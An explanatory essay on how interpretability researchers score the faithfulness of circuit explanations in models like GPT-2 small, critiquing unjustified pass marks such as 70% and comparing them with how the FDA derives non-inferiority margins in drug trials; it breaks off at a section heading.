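# How to set and justify pass marks for faithfulness claims in AI interpretability

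## Faithfulness scores and pass marks

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. A typical result is a claim that a small set of the network's internal parts together produce a particular behaviour. Such a claim can sound plausible even if the parts play little or no role in the behaviour, so researchers test it by altering the network's internals and scoring how much of the behaviour the parts account for. This score measures faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation of a model matches what the model computes.

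The pass mark is the faithfulness score a claim must reach before researchers accept it, and 70% is a familiar choice. Drug regulators have written rules for a similar problem, which is deciding how much worse a new treatment may be than an existing one.

### The Mary and John task

A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns every token in its vocabulary a number, called a logit, for how well it would fit as the next token. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. To get from text to logits, the model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, layer by layer. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, components called attention heads do part of this computation by moving information from one position in the text to another.

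*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". A simple way to solve the task is to collect the names, remove the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains. The team found 26 heads that seem to carry out roughly this procedure. Some detect that "John" has already occurred, others use that signal to turn attention away from "John", and a group called the Name Mover Heads copies the remaining name to the output. A subset of components like this, together with the connections between them, is called a circuit.

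The team scored the behaviour by the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". At zero the two names are equally likely, and each extra unit multiplies the odds of "Mary" over "John" by about 2.7, so a difference of 3.5 makes "Mary" about 33 times as likely. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small averages a difference of 3.56 and ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this measure to the probability of "Mary" because it cancels out the effect of components that raise the logits of names in general. The choice of measure can change the final score substantially.

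### Ablation, patching and the recovery score

The bluntest way to test a component is ablation, which removes its contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input. Zero is a poor choice in some models because it is arbitrary and later components may rely on the earlier one's usual output, so zeroing it can do damage unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero and switched to averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but remove the information about who is who.

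Activation patching is more targeted. It copies activations from one run of the model into another, and it takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the original sentence and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads an altered sentence that breaks the behaviour, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". No name repeats, both "Mary" and "John" would fit, and most of the preference for "Mary" should go.
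3. In the patched run, the model reads the altered sentence again, but the researcher overwrites the activations of the proposed components with the saved ones from the clean run.

If those components carry the behaviour, the preference for "Mary" should come back. The recovery score is the share of the lost preference that returns:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

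Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run, 0.5 in the corrupted run and 2.6 in the patched run. The corruption lowered the logit difference by 3.0 and the patch restored 2.1 of that, so the recovery score is 2.1 / 3.0, or 70%. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, scale their results this way, so that 0 matches the corrupted run and 1 matches the clean run.

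The 70% describes only the gap created by this particular corruption, so it doesn't mean that the circuit is 70% of the mechanism. Swapping in "Alice" removes the repetition of "John" but leaves the two candidate names unchanged, so the test detects components that deal with repetition and can miss ones that store the names. The same circuit could get a different score with a different altered sentence.

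The score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. GPT-2 small contains attention heads that push against the right answer, so a circuit that leaves them out can score above 1. Whether that is a fault depends on the researcher's goal. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the field uses "faithfulness" both for finding the parts that help with a task and for finding every part that affects it, including the harmful ones. A circuit without the opposing heads may do well on the first goal but badly on the second.

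### Sufficiency and necessity

A circuit is sufficient for a behaviour if the circuit alone reproduces it, and necessary if removing the circuit destroys it. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run gives evidence of sufficiency, and copying corrupted activations into a clean run gives evidence of necessity. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two operations are not symmetric. In a toy case where either of two components is enough to produce the output, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but removing one changes nothing. If the output needs both components, removing one breaks the behaviour, but restoring one does not bring it back.

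Real models show the same split. To test sufficiency, Wang and colleagues ablated the attention heads outside their circuit and left the other layers alone. The logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, which they report as 87% of the model's performance. That figure is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, without subtracting the corrupted run's from either. Calculated the same way, the running example's 2.6 out of 3.5 would score 74%, compared with 70% under the recovery formula.

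The team also tested necessity by knocking out all the Name Mover Heads at once, the heads that write the answer. The logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally do this job took it over. The Name Mover Heads were therefore not strictly necessary. A low necessity score can mean that a component is irrelevant or that other components can replace it.

A component can also pass a sufficiency test without explaining how the model reached its answer, because components late in the network receive the results of everything before them. For example, copying the last layer's entire output from the clean run into the corrupted run gives 100% recovery but doesn't show how the model found the name. The stricter version of the test prevents this by holding everything outside the circuit at corrupted or average values, so the circuit has to include the earlier steps too.

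### Two other kinds of score

Some explanations are small programs rather than sets of components. For the Mary and John task, the program might contain one variable, "the repeated name". Interchange intervention accuracy tests whether the network has a counterpart to that variable. The researcher runs the program on a sentence that repeats "John", then replaces the variable's value with the one from a sentence that repeats "Mary". This changes the program's answer to "John". The researcher makes the matching swap inside the network. The score is the share of such swaps after which the program and the network give the same answer.

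Swapping internal values between runs can expose a wrong explanation of a network that never makes a mistake. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a tiny network that answers "true" only when both of its inputs are true, and it is correct on all four possible inputs. The explanation assigns one internal unit to each input. The network answers "true" when the two units sum to more than 1.0, and with both inputs true they hold 0.50 and 0.55. But the first unit is also slightly affected by the second input, so it holds only 0.45 when the first input is true and the second is false. If that 0.45 is put into the run where both inputs are true, the sum is exactly 1.0 and the network answers "false". The explanation predicts "true", because the first input was true in both runs. Six of the 32 possible swaps go wrong like this,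 for a score of 81.25%. The explanation predicts "false" for 24 of the 32 swaps, so a network that always answered "false" would score 75%, only slightly less.

Loss recovered is the usual score for sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features at a time, in the hope that people can interpret each feature. The researcher replaces the original activations with the rewritten ones and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. "Loss" here is the prediction error, so lower is better. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the current form, measured on 1,000 text sequences that the autoencoder did not see in training:

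$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\text{loss with zeros} - \text{loss with rewritten activations}}{\text{loss with zeros} - \text{loss of the original model}}$$

This score uses the recovery formula, with a zeroed layer in place of the corrupted run. Zeroing a whole layer's activations badly damages a language model's performance, so the gap in the denominator is very large and even a poor reconstruction closes most of it. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a very large autoencoder on GPT-4 and got 98.2% on this measure. With the autoencoder spliced in, however, the model's loss matched that of a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

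### What a pass mark adds

A pass mark turns a score from a measurement into a decision. That decision can be wrong, either by accepting a wrong explanation or by rejecting a right one.

Wang and colleagues supply a good example of how the first error could happen. Alongside their full circuit they tested a cruder one that left out both the backup heads and the heads that oppose the right answer. Its logit difference came within 0.1 of the whole model's, closer than the 0.46 of the full circuit. By that score the cruder account wins. Yet when the team removed the same heads from the crude circuit and from the model, the model carried on much better than the circuit did, because it still had its spares. The crude circuit matched the model's output while missing part of its mechanism. (The full circuit was not safe either. A search for the most damaging removals found sets of heads that drove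 circuit and model apart by up to 3.09, nearly the whole of the original 3.56.)

The second error is easy to produce in the toy case where the output needs two components. If a researcher correctly claims that the first component takes part, and tests the claim by restoring only that component, the recovery score is zero. The claim then fails at any pass mark above zero, even though it is true.

Raising the pass mark means accepting fewer wrong explanations but rejecting more right ones. The best mark depends on how much harm each mistake does, which varies enormously. A researcher looking for leads may lose a week to a false one, while a company that trusts a wrong account of why its model is safe may release an unsafe model. Any standard must also account for the size of the explanation, since the entire network, offered as an explanation of itself, scores 100%. Heimersheim and Nanda regard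 80% recovery from 1% of the components as more impressive than 90% from 10%.

Chance contributes to both errors because a score comes from a limited sample of prompts. To account for this, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) requires the lower end of a confidence interval, not just the average, to clear the pass mark. The pass mark itself has to be chosen beforehand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, proposes a framework of scores but acknowledges that the thresholds "may lack theoretical grounding and will need empirical calibration".

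### Why drug regulation is a useful comparison

Companies often test a new drug against an existing one instead of a placebo, for instance because it would be wrong to leave patients untreated. If the new drug has another advantage, such as being cheaper or easier to take, it is enough to show that it is not much worse than the existing one. Before the trial begins, somebody has to set a number for how much worse it can be, called the non-inferiority margin.

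Similarly, an explanation of a model will not match the model perfectly, and it is valuable because it is simpler, so we again have to decide how large a shortfall to allow. Regulators have had to set such limits in writing and give reasons that others could challenge.

The comparison with drug trials is limited because a recovery score is a proxy, whereas a good drug trial counts things that matter in themselves, such as deaths or cured infections. Restoring the preference for "Mary" matters only if it helps people predict what the model will do on a new prompt, or change it without breaking something else, and a higher score does not guarantee either. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 200 sparse autoencoders on eight measures and found that gains on the standard proxy scores did not reliably bring gains in practical use. One design scored slightly worse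 on the proxies but much better at keeping separate concepts apart. A margin in a drug trial can translate directly into a number of extra deaths, but the practical effect of the 30% missing from a 70% recovery score is unclear until someone ties it to a particular use of the explanation.

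## Where the 70% figure and other current cutoffs come from

The 70% mark appears in Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for judging claims that a circuit carries out a particular computation. Its page *Criterion I2 — Sufficiency* gives two tests. One is to ablate everything outside the circuit and check that the circuit alone reaches at least 70% of the full model's performance. The other is to patch the circuit's activations from a clean run into a corrupted run, where recovering 70% of the difference between the two runs "is a standard threshold".

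The page gives no reason for the 70% figure and cites nobody who uses it as a standard. There appears to be no published derivation either. The framework's formal specification, *Internal Validity*, last updated in May 2026, repeats the figure and adds more cutoffs without explaining them: a score above 0.90 is strong, 0.70 to 0.90 is moderate, and 0.50 to 0.70 is weak. A third page, *D01 — Circuit Faithfulness*, gives interpretations for recovery above 90% and below 50% but has no cutoff at 70%.

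The 70% cutoff is also used with two different formulas. The specification divides the circuit's score by the full model's, while the patching test first subtracts the corrupted run's score from both. In the earlier example, the logit difference was 3.5 in the clean run and 0.5 in the corrupted run. A circuit that reaches 2.5 scores 71% under the specification and passes, but scores 67% under the patching test and fails.

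The project does not treat 70% as enough on its own. Its *Design Principles* reject any single summary score for a circuit. The project also asks researchers to commit to a number before they collect data, and *Criterion C1 — Falsifiability* gives an example from the project's own work. The claim that one layer of GPT-2 small is central to subject–verb agreement fails unless the layer's interchange intervention accuracy beats a random baseline by at least 0.10 in two of three runs. The 0.10 is no better explained than the 70%, but it is at least a margin over a baseline. Committing in advance is valuable because it stops researchers from moving the mark after seeing the result, but it does not justify choosing one number over another.

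The 70% figure is one project's proposal, so the word "standard" seems too strong. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a 2025 survey of the field, lists the lack of accepted faithfulness metrics as an open problem.

### The reference scores: 87%, 89.5% and 93%

The sufficiency page lists the 70% mark alongside three published scores for circuits in GPT-2 small: 87% for the Mary and John task, 89.5% for the Greater-Than task, and 93% for subject–verb agreement. Under the project's *Criterion M5 — Calibration*, researchers should interpret every new score by comparing it with published ones like these.

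The three scores measure different things. The 87% is a share of a logit difference. The 89.5% comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* by Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023). They prompted GPT-2 small with sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and calculated the total probability it put on valid end years (33 onwards) minus the total on invalid ones. This averaged 81.7%. It fell to 72.7% when only the paths in their circuit received the real year and every other path received a sentence whose start year ended in "01". They report this as 89.5% of the original (the rounded figures give 89.0%) and call the circuit "mostly sufficient". Neither paper subtracts a corrupted baseline, so neither score is directly comparable with 70% of a clean–corrupted gap. The project credits the 93% to Lazo and colleagues (2025) but does not state how they ablated the rest of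 the model.

Copying scores from paper to paper also introduces errors. The specification gives the Name Mover Heads a necessity score of about 0.87, based on the claim that ablating them reduces the logit difference from 3.56 to 0.46. But 0.46 is the gap between the full model's logit difference and the whole circuit's, not the logit difference that remains without the Name Mover Heads. Wang and colleagues found that ablating those heads reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

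The published scores would not justify a minimum even if they were accurate. Researchers tend to publish the circuits that score well, so these scores leave out many of the failures that a pass mark has to exclude. The lowest of the three scores is 87%, and nothing explains setting the cutoff 17 points lower, at 70%. A circuit can also score high and still give an incomplete account. The cruder circuit for the Mary and John task, for example, would score about 97%.

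The 87% figure depends heavily on the method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, found the Mary and John circuit much less faithful than reported when they tested it more precisely. Mechanistic Validity gives a range from 87% down to below 50% depending on the type of ablation, so the choice of how to remove the rest of the model could determine whether one of the field's best-studied circuits passes a 70% mark. The project's own *Case Study* of this circuit concludes that it is hard to say whether 87% is "good" without known-correct circuits to compare it with.

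The project describes one of its results, an interchange intervention accuracy of 0.48, as competitive because published scores run from 0.40 to 0.60. Comparison with published scores can show that a result is typical, but not whether it is good enough to rely on.

### Cutoffs in other papers

Other papers use different cutoffs. *GKnow* (2026), a study of gender bias, looks for the smallest circuits that recover at least 80% of the model's performance. *Failure by Interference* (2025), on why models make mistakes with brackets, counts a circuit as faithful at an average score of 0.9. *The Validation Gap* (2025), on arithmetic, adds edges (connections between components) 20 at a time until the score is between 99% and 101%. None of these papers gives a reason for its cutoff where it sets it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist that includes sufficiency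 evidence but does not specify how much.

The choice of cutoff can reverse a paper's conclusion. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, continued training GPT-2 small in two ways, once on ordinary text and once with small adversarial changes to the model's inputs, which makes a model more robust. Elimadi then counted how many edges each version needed to reach a given recovery score on the Mary and John task:

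| Recovery required | Edges, ordinary model | Edges, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

With a 70% pass mark, the ordinary model seems to have the simpler mechanism, but with a 90% mark it needs four times as many edges as the robust model. Elimadi reports several levels to avoid relying on "a single arbitrary threshold", but still holds that nothing below 85% counts as a faithful circuit. Elimadi does not derive this minimum, which would reject circuits that Mechanistic Validity accepts.

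Elimadi gives a better defence of a different cutoff in the same paper. Before comparing circuits, Elimadi required the ordinary model to prefer the right name at least 90% of the time and the robust model at least 85%. These marks are low enough to allow for the usual drift during further training, but far above the 55.4% that a model scored when it had failed to learn the task.

How strict a cutoff is also depends on the measure. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for circuits on the same task under 15,840 combinations of published settings, using one acceptance rule scaled to each measure. Only 0.3% of combinations failed to produce an acceptable circuit when the measure was how much removing the circuit damages performance, compared with 78% when it was how well the circuit works alone.

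### Bars set before the analysis

Mechanistic Validity, in *Construct Validity*, knows of no published circuit paper that states in advance a numerical result that would refute its claim. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, comes close. McCann trained a very small transformer to track nested brackets, wrote down an explanation of how it works, and set four bars before the analysis:

- The explanation's output probabilities must differ from the model's by less than 10⁻⁴ on a standard measure, KL divergence, which is zero when the two match exactly.
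- The weights must match to within a mean squared error of 10⁻³.
- The predicted and measured effects of patching single components must correlate above 0.99.
- The predicted and measured effects of ablating single components must also correlate above 0.99.

McCann chose 10⁻⁴ so that doubling the test set would reveal no new disagreements, and equated 10⁻³ with about 1% of a typical weight. There is no stated reason for 0.99.

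The output test missed its bar, at 1.74 × 10⁻⁴, and McCann reported a near miss instead of relaxing the bar. The other three tests passed, but McCann acknowledges that they could hardly have failed. The explanation was a rewritten copy of the trained model, so its weights matched automatically. The correlations passed only after McCann replaced the original method of predicting effects, which had given correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 across five training runs. The new method equals the ablation effect by a mathematical identity, apart from rounding. The bar stayed at 0.99, but meeting it no longer tested the explanation. When McCann applied the bars to separately trained copies of the model, where failure was possible, the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69.

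McCann also built a decoy by blurring some of the model's output weights. On the output measure, the decoy scored 0.226 and the real model scored 0.000232. This gap would justify a pass mark almost anywhere between the two scores, and the real model would meet it. The near miss is therefore probably due more to a strict pass mark than to a bad explanation, although a subtler decoy would narrow the range of justifiable pass marks.

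Some projects make their criteria harder to change. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) describes archiving a digital fingerprint of the criteria before any measurement, with a rule against lowering them. All three of its first-stage tests failed. One required at least 25 of 50 cases to be measurable, but only 11 were.

### Rankings without a pass mark

It is also possible to avoid a cutoff. The MIB benchmark from Mueller and colleagues scores methods for finding circuits, not individual circuits. Each method proposes circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and the benchmark calculates the recovery score $f$ at each size $k$. It then summarises the resulting curve in two ways:

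$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a perfect score of 1, so 0 is best and scores above 1 count against the method.

Neither number comes with a pass mark, and Mueller and colleagues note that the best and worst possible values are hard to anticipate in a realistic network. Because $k$ runs from 0 to 1, half of its range covers circuits containing more than half of the model's edges. Under the benchmark's formula, a method that recovers nothing until it includes the entire model gets a CMD of 0.75 rather than 1. Mechanistic Validity lists a CMD of about 0.75 for random circuits on the Mary and John task and 0.035 for the best method in its table.

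Later papers use this approach. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reports CPR, and *MechRL* (2026) compares the sizes of circuits with the same faithfulness score. These are sensible ways to choose between methods, but someone deciding whether to rely on a particular circuit still needs a pass mark.

### The reasons behind the numbers

The justifications for these cutoffs fall into a few groups:

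| Reason | Examples |
|---|---|
| None stated | Mechanistic Validity's 70%, *GKnow*'s 80%, Elimadi's 85%, the 0.9 in *Failure by Interference*, the 99–101% in *The Validation Gap*, McCann's 0.99 |
| Precedent | Mechanistic Validity's use of 87%, 89.5% and 93% to interpret new scores |
| Feasibility | McCann's 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, which reflect what the test can resolve and the size of the weights |
| Derivation from use | Mahale's agreement rule, in part |

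The most common practice is to give no reason for the cutoff. Several of these numbers, such as 70, 80 and 90, were probably chosen because they are round, but nobody offers that as a justification. The tally doesn't show how common each practice is across the field, because it covers a small, unsystematic set of works, mostly recent preprints and many of them on GPT-2 small. A researcher may also have a good reason for a number without writing it down.

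One researcher has argued informally that the pass mark for large models should be about 99% of the loss explained. The researcher bases this on rough arithmetic, without spelling it out, and allows that a particular use might need a much higher or lower figure. Someone might want a mark that high because the GPT-4 autoencoder from Gao and colleagues made the model perform much worse despite scoring above 98%.

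Mahale comes closest to basing a cutoff on how the result will be used. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation on how those systems work. Mahale argues that an audit is worth commissioning only if two auditors would reach the same conclusion, and so measures how often different defensible settings lead to the same statement about the model. To be fit for filing, the most common statement must account for at least 95%, 90% or 80% of the results, depending on how much disagreement the assessor tolerates. The most common statement, which placed the behaviour mainly in the model's early layers, accounted for 41.1% of the results. The second most common, which placed it in the late layers, accounted for 28.5%.

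This ties the pass mark to a decision someone has to make. But the 80%, 90% and 95% cutoffs are still Mahale's judgement of what an assessor would plausibly accept. And the score measures agreement between analysts, who could all agree on an unfaithful explanation.

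## How drug regulators derive a non-inferiority margin

Drug regulators also rely on judgement when they set a margin, but they first estimate from past trials how much benefit the existing drug provides. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out the procedure in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). This guidance is not legally binding, so a company can propose another method that meets the legal requirements.

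The procedure exists because a non-inferiority trial usually has no placebo group. A trial with a placebo group can show by itself whether the new drug works better than placebo. A non-inferiority trial compares the new drug only with the existing one, called the active control. If the two groups do equally well, both drugs may have worked or neither may have, so the evidence that the existing drug works has to come from earlier trials.

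### M1 and M2

The FDA uses two margins. M1 is the existing drug's whole effect over placebo, which regulators have to assume it will also have in the new trial. A new drug that is worse than the existing one by less than M1 is still better than a placebo. M2 is the largest loss of the existing drug's effect that would be clinically acceptable.

Suppose the existing drug cures 40% of patients and a placebo cures 30%, so M1 is 10 percentage points. If a new drug must keep at least half of that benefit, M2 is 5 points. M2 can never be larger than M1, even if doctors would consider a larger loss unimportant, because a drug with no effect could then pass.

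The steps run in this order:

1. Pool the past placebo-controlled trials of the existing drug. The pool has to include trials that found no effect, unless there is a very good reason to leave one out, because dropping them inflates M1.
2. Calculate a 95% confidence interval for the pooled effect and take the end nearest to zero as M1. This is a deliberately pessimistic estimate of what the existing drug does.
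3. Lower M1 further if there are specific reasons to doubt that the drug will do as well in the new trial. The FDA calls this discounting and advises against doing it automatically, for instance by always taking half. If the drug worked less well in women, say, and the new trial has many more women, the old data can show how large the reduction should be.
4. Choose M2 by clinical judgement, once M1 is settled.
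5. Run the new trial and calculate a 95% interval for how much worse the new drug is. The drug passes if the whole interval lies below M2.

Written as a statistical test, with $C$ and $T$ for the results on the control and the test drug and higher values meaning better results, step 5 is:

$$H_0: C - T \ge M_2 \qquad\qquad H_a: C - T < M_2$$

The null hypothesis, $H_0$, is that the new drug is unacceptably worse than the old one, and the trial must provide enough evidence to reject it. A small trial produces a wide confidence interval that will probably cross M2, so a company is unlikely to pass by collecting too little data to detect a problem. A drug can still pass when the trial shows it is worse than the old one. For example, if M2 is 5 points and the interval runs from 1 to 4 points worse, the drug passes.

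Both quantities have counterparts for a circuit. M1 is the gap between a perfect score and the score a wrong explanation would get on the same test. M2 is the part of that gap that can be lost while the circuit is still adequate for its intended use. A 70% cutoff set on its own doesn't take M1 into account. In the swap test from Geiger and colleagues, always answering "false" scores 75%, so M1 is at most 25 points. A 70% pass mark allows a loss of 30 points, so a network that ignores its inputs would pass.

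### Reteplase and tenecteplase

Reteplase dissolves the blood clots that cause heart attacks. Its maker tested it against an older drug, streptokinase, in a trial called INJECT. In the pooled placebo-controlled trials, streptokinase had lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower bound of 2.1 points, which became M1. The FDA decided on clinical grounds that any new drug of this type should keep at least half of the benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. INJECT therefore had to rule out more than about 10 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. It did, and the FDA approved reteplase in late 1996. According to *Trials demonstrate clot-busting superiority*, reteplase was the first new drug of its kind to win approval solely on comparative trials.

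The margin of 1.05 points is half of the pessimistic estimate of the benefit, but only 40% of the best estimate of 2.6 points. If the best estimate was right, reteplase had to keep about 60% of the benefit rather than half.

For tenecteplase, the FDA set the margin as a ratio of death rates instead of a difference. In the streptokinase trials, the death rate on placebo had been falling over time. If a drug prevents a fixed share of deaths, it prevents fewer deaths when fewer patients would have died without it, so the FDA could no longer rely on the old trials' benefit of 2.1 percentage points in a new trial.

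The FDA uses a hypothetical drug that prevents a quarter of treatment failures to show how a fixed difference can produce a badly wrong margin. Where 80% of untreated patients fail, the drug lowers the rate to 60%, a benefit of 20 points. Where only 20% fail, it lowers the rate to 15%, a benefit of 5 points. The risk ratio is 0.75 in both settings, but using the 20 points from the first setting as M1 in the second would make the margin four times the drug's real effect.

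The existing drug in the tenecteplase trial was alteplase. Past trials suggested that the death rate on alteplase was at most 0.78 of the rate on placebo, a reduction of at least 0.22. To keep half of that, tenecteplase needed a reduction of at least 0.11, or a death rate no higher than 0.89 of the placebo rate. The new trial had no placebo group, but dividing one ratio by the other cancels the placebo rate:

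$$\frac{\text{tenecteplase}/\text{placebo}}{\text{alteplase}/\text{placebo}} = \frac{0.89}{0.78} = 1.14$$

The trial, ASSENT II, had to show that the death rate on tenecteplase was less than 1.14 times the rate on alteplase. The upper bound on this ratio was 1.104, and the FDA approved the drug. If alteplase worked as well in ASSENT II as it had before, the death rate on tenecteplase was at most about 1.104 × 0.78 = 0.86 times what it would have been on placebo.

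Both trials used one-sided 95% intervals, which are more lenient than the FDA's usual two-sided 95% interval. A drug whose true loss is exactly at the margin has a 5% chance of passing instead of 2.5%.

### The constancy assumption

Multiplying by 0.78 depends on the constancy assumption, which is that the existing drug works as well in the new trial as it did in past trials. Researchers can't confirm this in the new trial without a placebo group.

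Setting M2 well below M1 protects against moderate failures of constancy as well as against an unacceptable loss of benefit. In the example with cure rates of 40% and 30%, M1 was 10 points and M2 was 5. If the existing drug's true effect in the new trial is only 8 points, a new drug that loses less than 5 of them still has an effect of more than 3 points, so it works, although it may not have kept half of the benefit. But if the true effect has shrunk to 4 points, a new drug could pass and be slightly worse than a placebo.

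Constancy can fail because standard treatment improves. ACE inhibitors repeatedly reduced deaths from heart failure when doctors added them to the treatments of the time. Standard treatment now also includes beta blockers and spironolactone, and the FDA considers it unknown whether ACE inhibitors still have the same effect when added to those drugs.

The evidence for constancy is sometimes better. Six placebo-controlled trials, published between 1989 and 1993, tested the anticoagulant warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. One trial enrolled only patients who had recently had a stroke or a brief warning stroke. Its placebo group had strokes and related events at a rate of 13.3% a year, compared with 3% to 8% in the other five trials. Warfarin still prevented about the same proportion of these events as in most of the other trials, which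 the FDA found fairly reassuring about the relative effect. The absolute effect was not constant, because preventing the same proportion of events prevents more of them when the rate is higher. Constancy can therefore depend on the scale used, so the choice of scale also needs to be justified.

### Assay sensitivity

Assay sensitivity is a trial's ability to show a difference when one exists. A trial that lacks it makes any two drugs look alike, and in a non-inferiority trial that result counts as success.

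The FDA first checks whether past trials reliably showed that the existing drug beat placebo. In depression, anxiety, insomnia and pain, they often did not, even when the trials were well run and the drug was effective. A new trial in one of these conditions might also be unable to detect the existing drug's advantage over placebo, so a finding of non-inferiority may not be evidence that the new drug works.

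Aspirin after a heart attack has the same problem. Five of six large trials favoured aspirin, but in the largest, with about 4,500 patients, 10.9% died on aspirin and 9.7% on placebo. The pooled risk ratio was 0.86, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.08. There is no M1 because the interval includes 1, which means no effect. The FDA therefore concludes that a trial that measures deaths can't use aspirin as its active control. It also rules out dropping the largest trial from the pool just because its result differs. More generally, Fleming (2007) says in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials* that the existing treatment's effect should be substantial, precisely estimated and relevant to the setting of the new trial.

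The new trial also has to be well run. Suppose 80% of patients recover on the existing drug, 60% on the new one and 50% on placebo. The new drug is 20 points worse, so it should fail a trial with a 15-point margin. But suppose half of the patients in each group never take their pills and recover at the placebo rate. Recovery then falls to 65% on the existing drug and 55% on the new one, a gap of only 10 points, and the new drug will pass if the trial is large enough.

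In a trial against placebo, the same carelessness would halve the new drug's lead from 10 points to 5 and make approval less likely. A company therefore has a strong reason to run a careful trial if it wants to show superiority, but a weaker one if it wants to show non-inferiority. Missed doses, wrongly diagnosed patients, poor measurements and dropouts can all make the groups' results more similar. So can the usual practice of analysing every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they never took the drug. This tends to understate differences, which is cautious in a superiority trial but not in a non-inferiority trial.

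A placebo group would solve much of this, because researchers could check directly whether the trial distinguished the existing drug from no treatment. Doctors often can't include one because withholding treatment could harm patients. Interpretability researchers can nearly always include an equivalent control by scoring a deliberately wrong circuit on the same prompts with the same ablation. They then mostly don't need the constancy assumption, unless they judge a new circuit by scores that other people got with other methods, as Mechanistic Validity does when it uses 87% as a reference.

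### Fixed-margin and synthesis methods

There are two ways to combine the old trials with the new one. The procedure above is the fixed-margin method, also called the 95%-95% method because it uses one 95% interval to set the margin and another to test it. The synthesis method skips the margin and estimates the new drug's effect over placebo in one calculation. It adds the new drug's advantage over the control to the control's past advantage over placebo:

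$$(T - C_{\text{new}}) + (C_{\text{past}} - P) = T - P$$

This works only if the control performs the same in both settings, so the synthesis method needs constancy just as much.

The two methods differ in how much uncertainty they allow for. A standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance, and a 95% interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. With $SE_H$ for the historical trials and $SE_N$ for the new one, the standard error of the combined estimate is:

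$$\text{fixed margin: } SE_H + SE_N \qquad\qquad \text{synthesis: } \sqrt{SE_H^2 + SE_N^2}$$

The fixed-margin method always gives the larger figure because it in effect assumes that the chance errors in both sets of trials are large and in the unhelpful direction. The synthesis formula takes into account that this is unlikely when the sets are independent. If the two standard errors are equal, the fixed-margin figure is 41% larger.

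The synthesis method can therefore pass a drug with fewer patients, but it makes no allowance for constancy failing. The FDA generally wants the fixed-margin method for ruling out M1, where a mistake could mean approving a drug that does nothing, and accepts the synthesis method for M2. With the synthesis method, researchers fix only the fraction of the effect to keep, such as half, and not a number of deaths or cures, so nobody can judge before the trial whether the permitted loss is tolerable.

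The FDA applies both methods to ximelagatran, an anticoagulant that its developers tested against warfarin. In the six older trials, patients on warfarin had 0.361 times as many strokes and related events as patients on placebo, with a confidence interval from 0.248 to 0.527. At the upper end, where warfarin's benefit is smallest, going without warfarin multiplies the risk by 1/0.527, or 1.898, and this is M1. The FDA set M2 at half of M1 on a logarithmic scale, which is the square root of 1.898, or 1.378.

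In the new trial, the event rate on ximelagatran was 1.39 times the rate on warfarin, with an interval from 0.91 to 2.12. The upper end is above both M2 and M1, so the trial could not rule out that ximelagatran was no better than a placebo. The result was also compatible with the drug being slightly better than warfarin.

For the synthesis method, the FDA used logarithms of the same ratios: 0.329 for ximelagatran against warfarin, with a standard error of 0.216, and −1.02 for warfarin against placebo, with a standard error of 0.154. Because the aim is to keep half of warfarin's effect, the historical figures count at half weight:

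$$\frac{0.329 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1.02)}{\sqrt{0.216^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.154\right)^2}} = -0.79$$

To pass, the drug needs a value below −1.96. Using the fixed-margin standard error in the denominator gives −0.62, so the drug fails either way.

"Half" also has more than one meaning here. For tenecteplase, the FDA halved the reduction in risk. The same calculation for warfarin would halve a 47.3% reduction and give a limit of 0.7635/0.527, or 1.45. That is more lenient than 1.378, although the retained fraction is 50% in both cases. A retained fraction is incomplete without its scale, just as a 70% faithfulness score is incomplete without its formula.

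### Why regulators usually keep half

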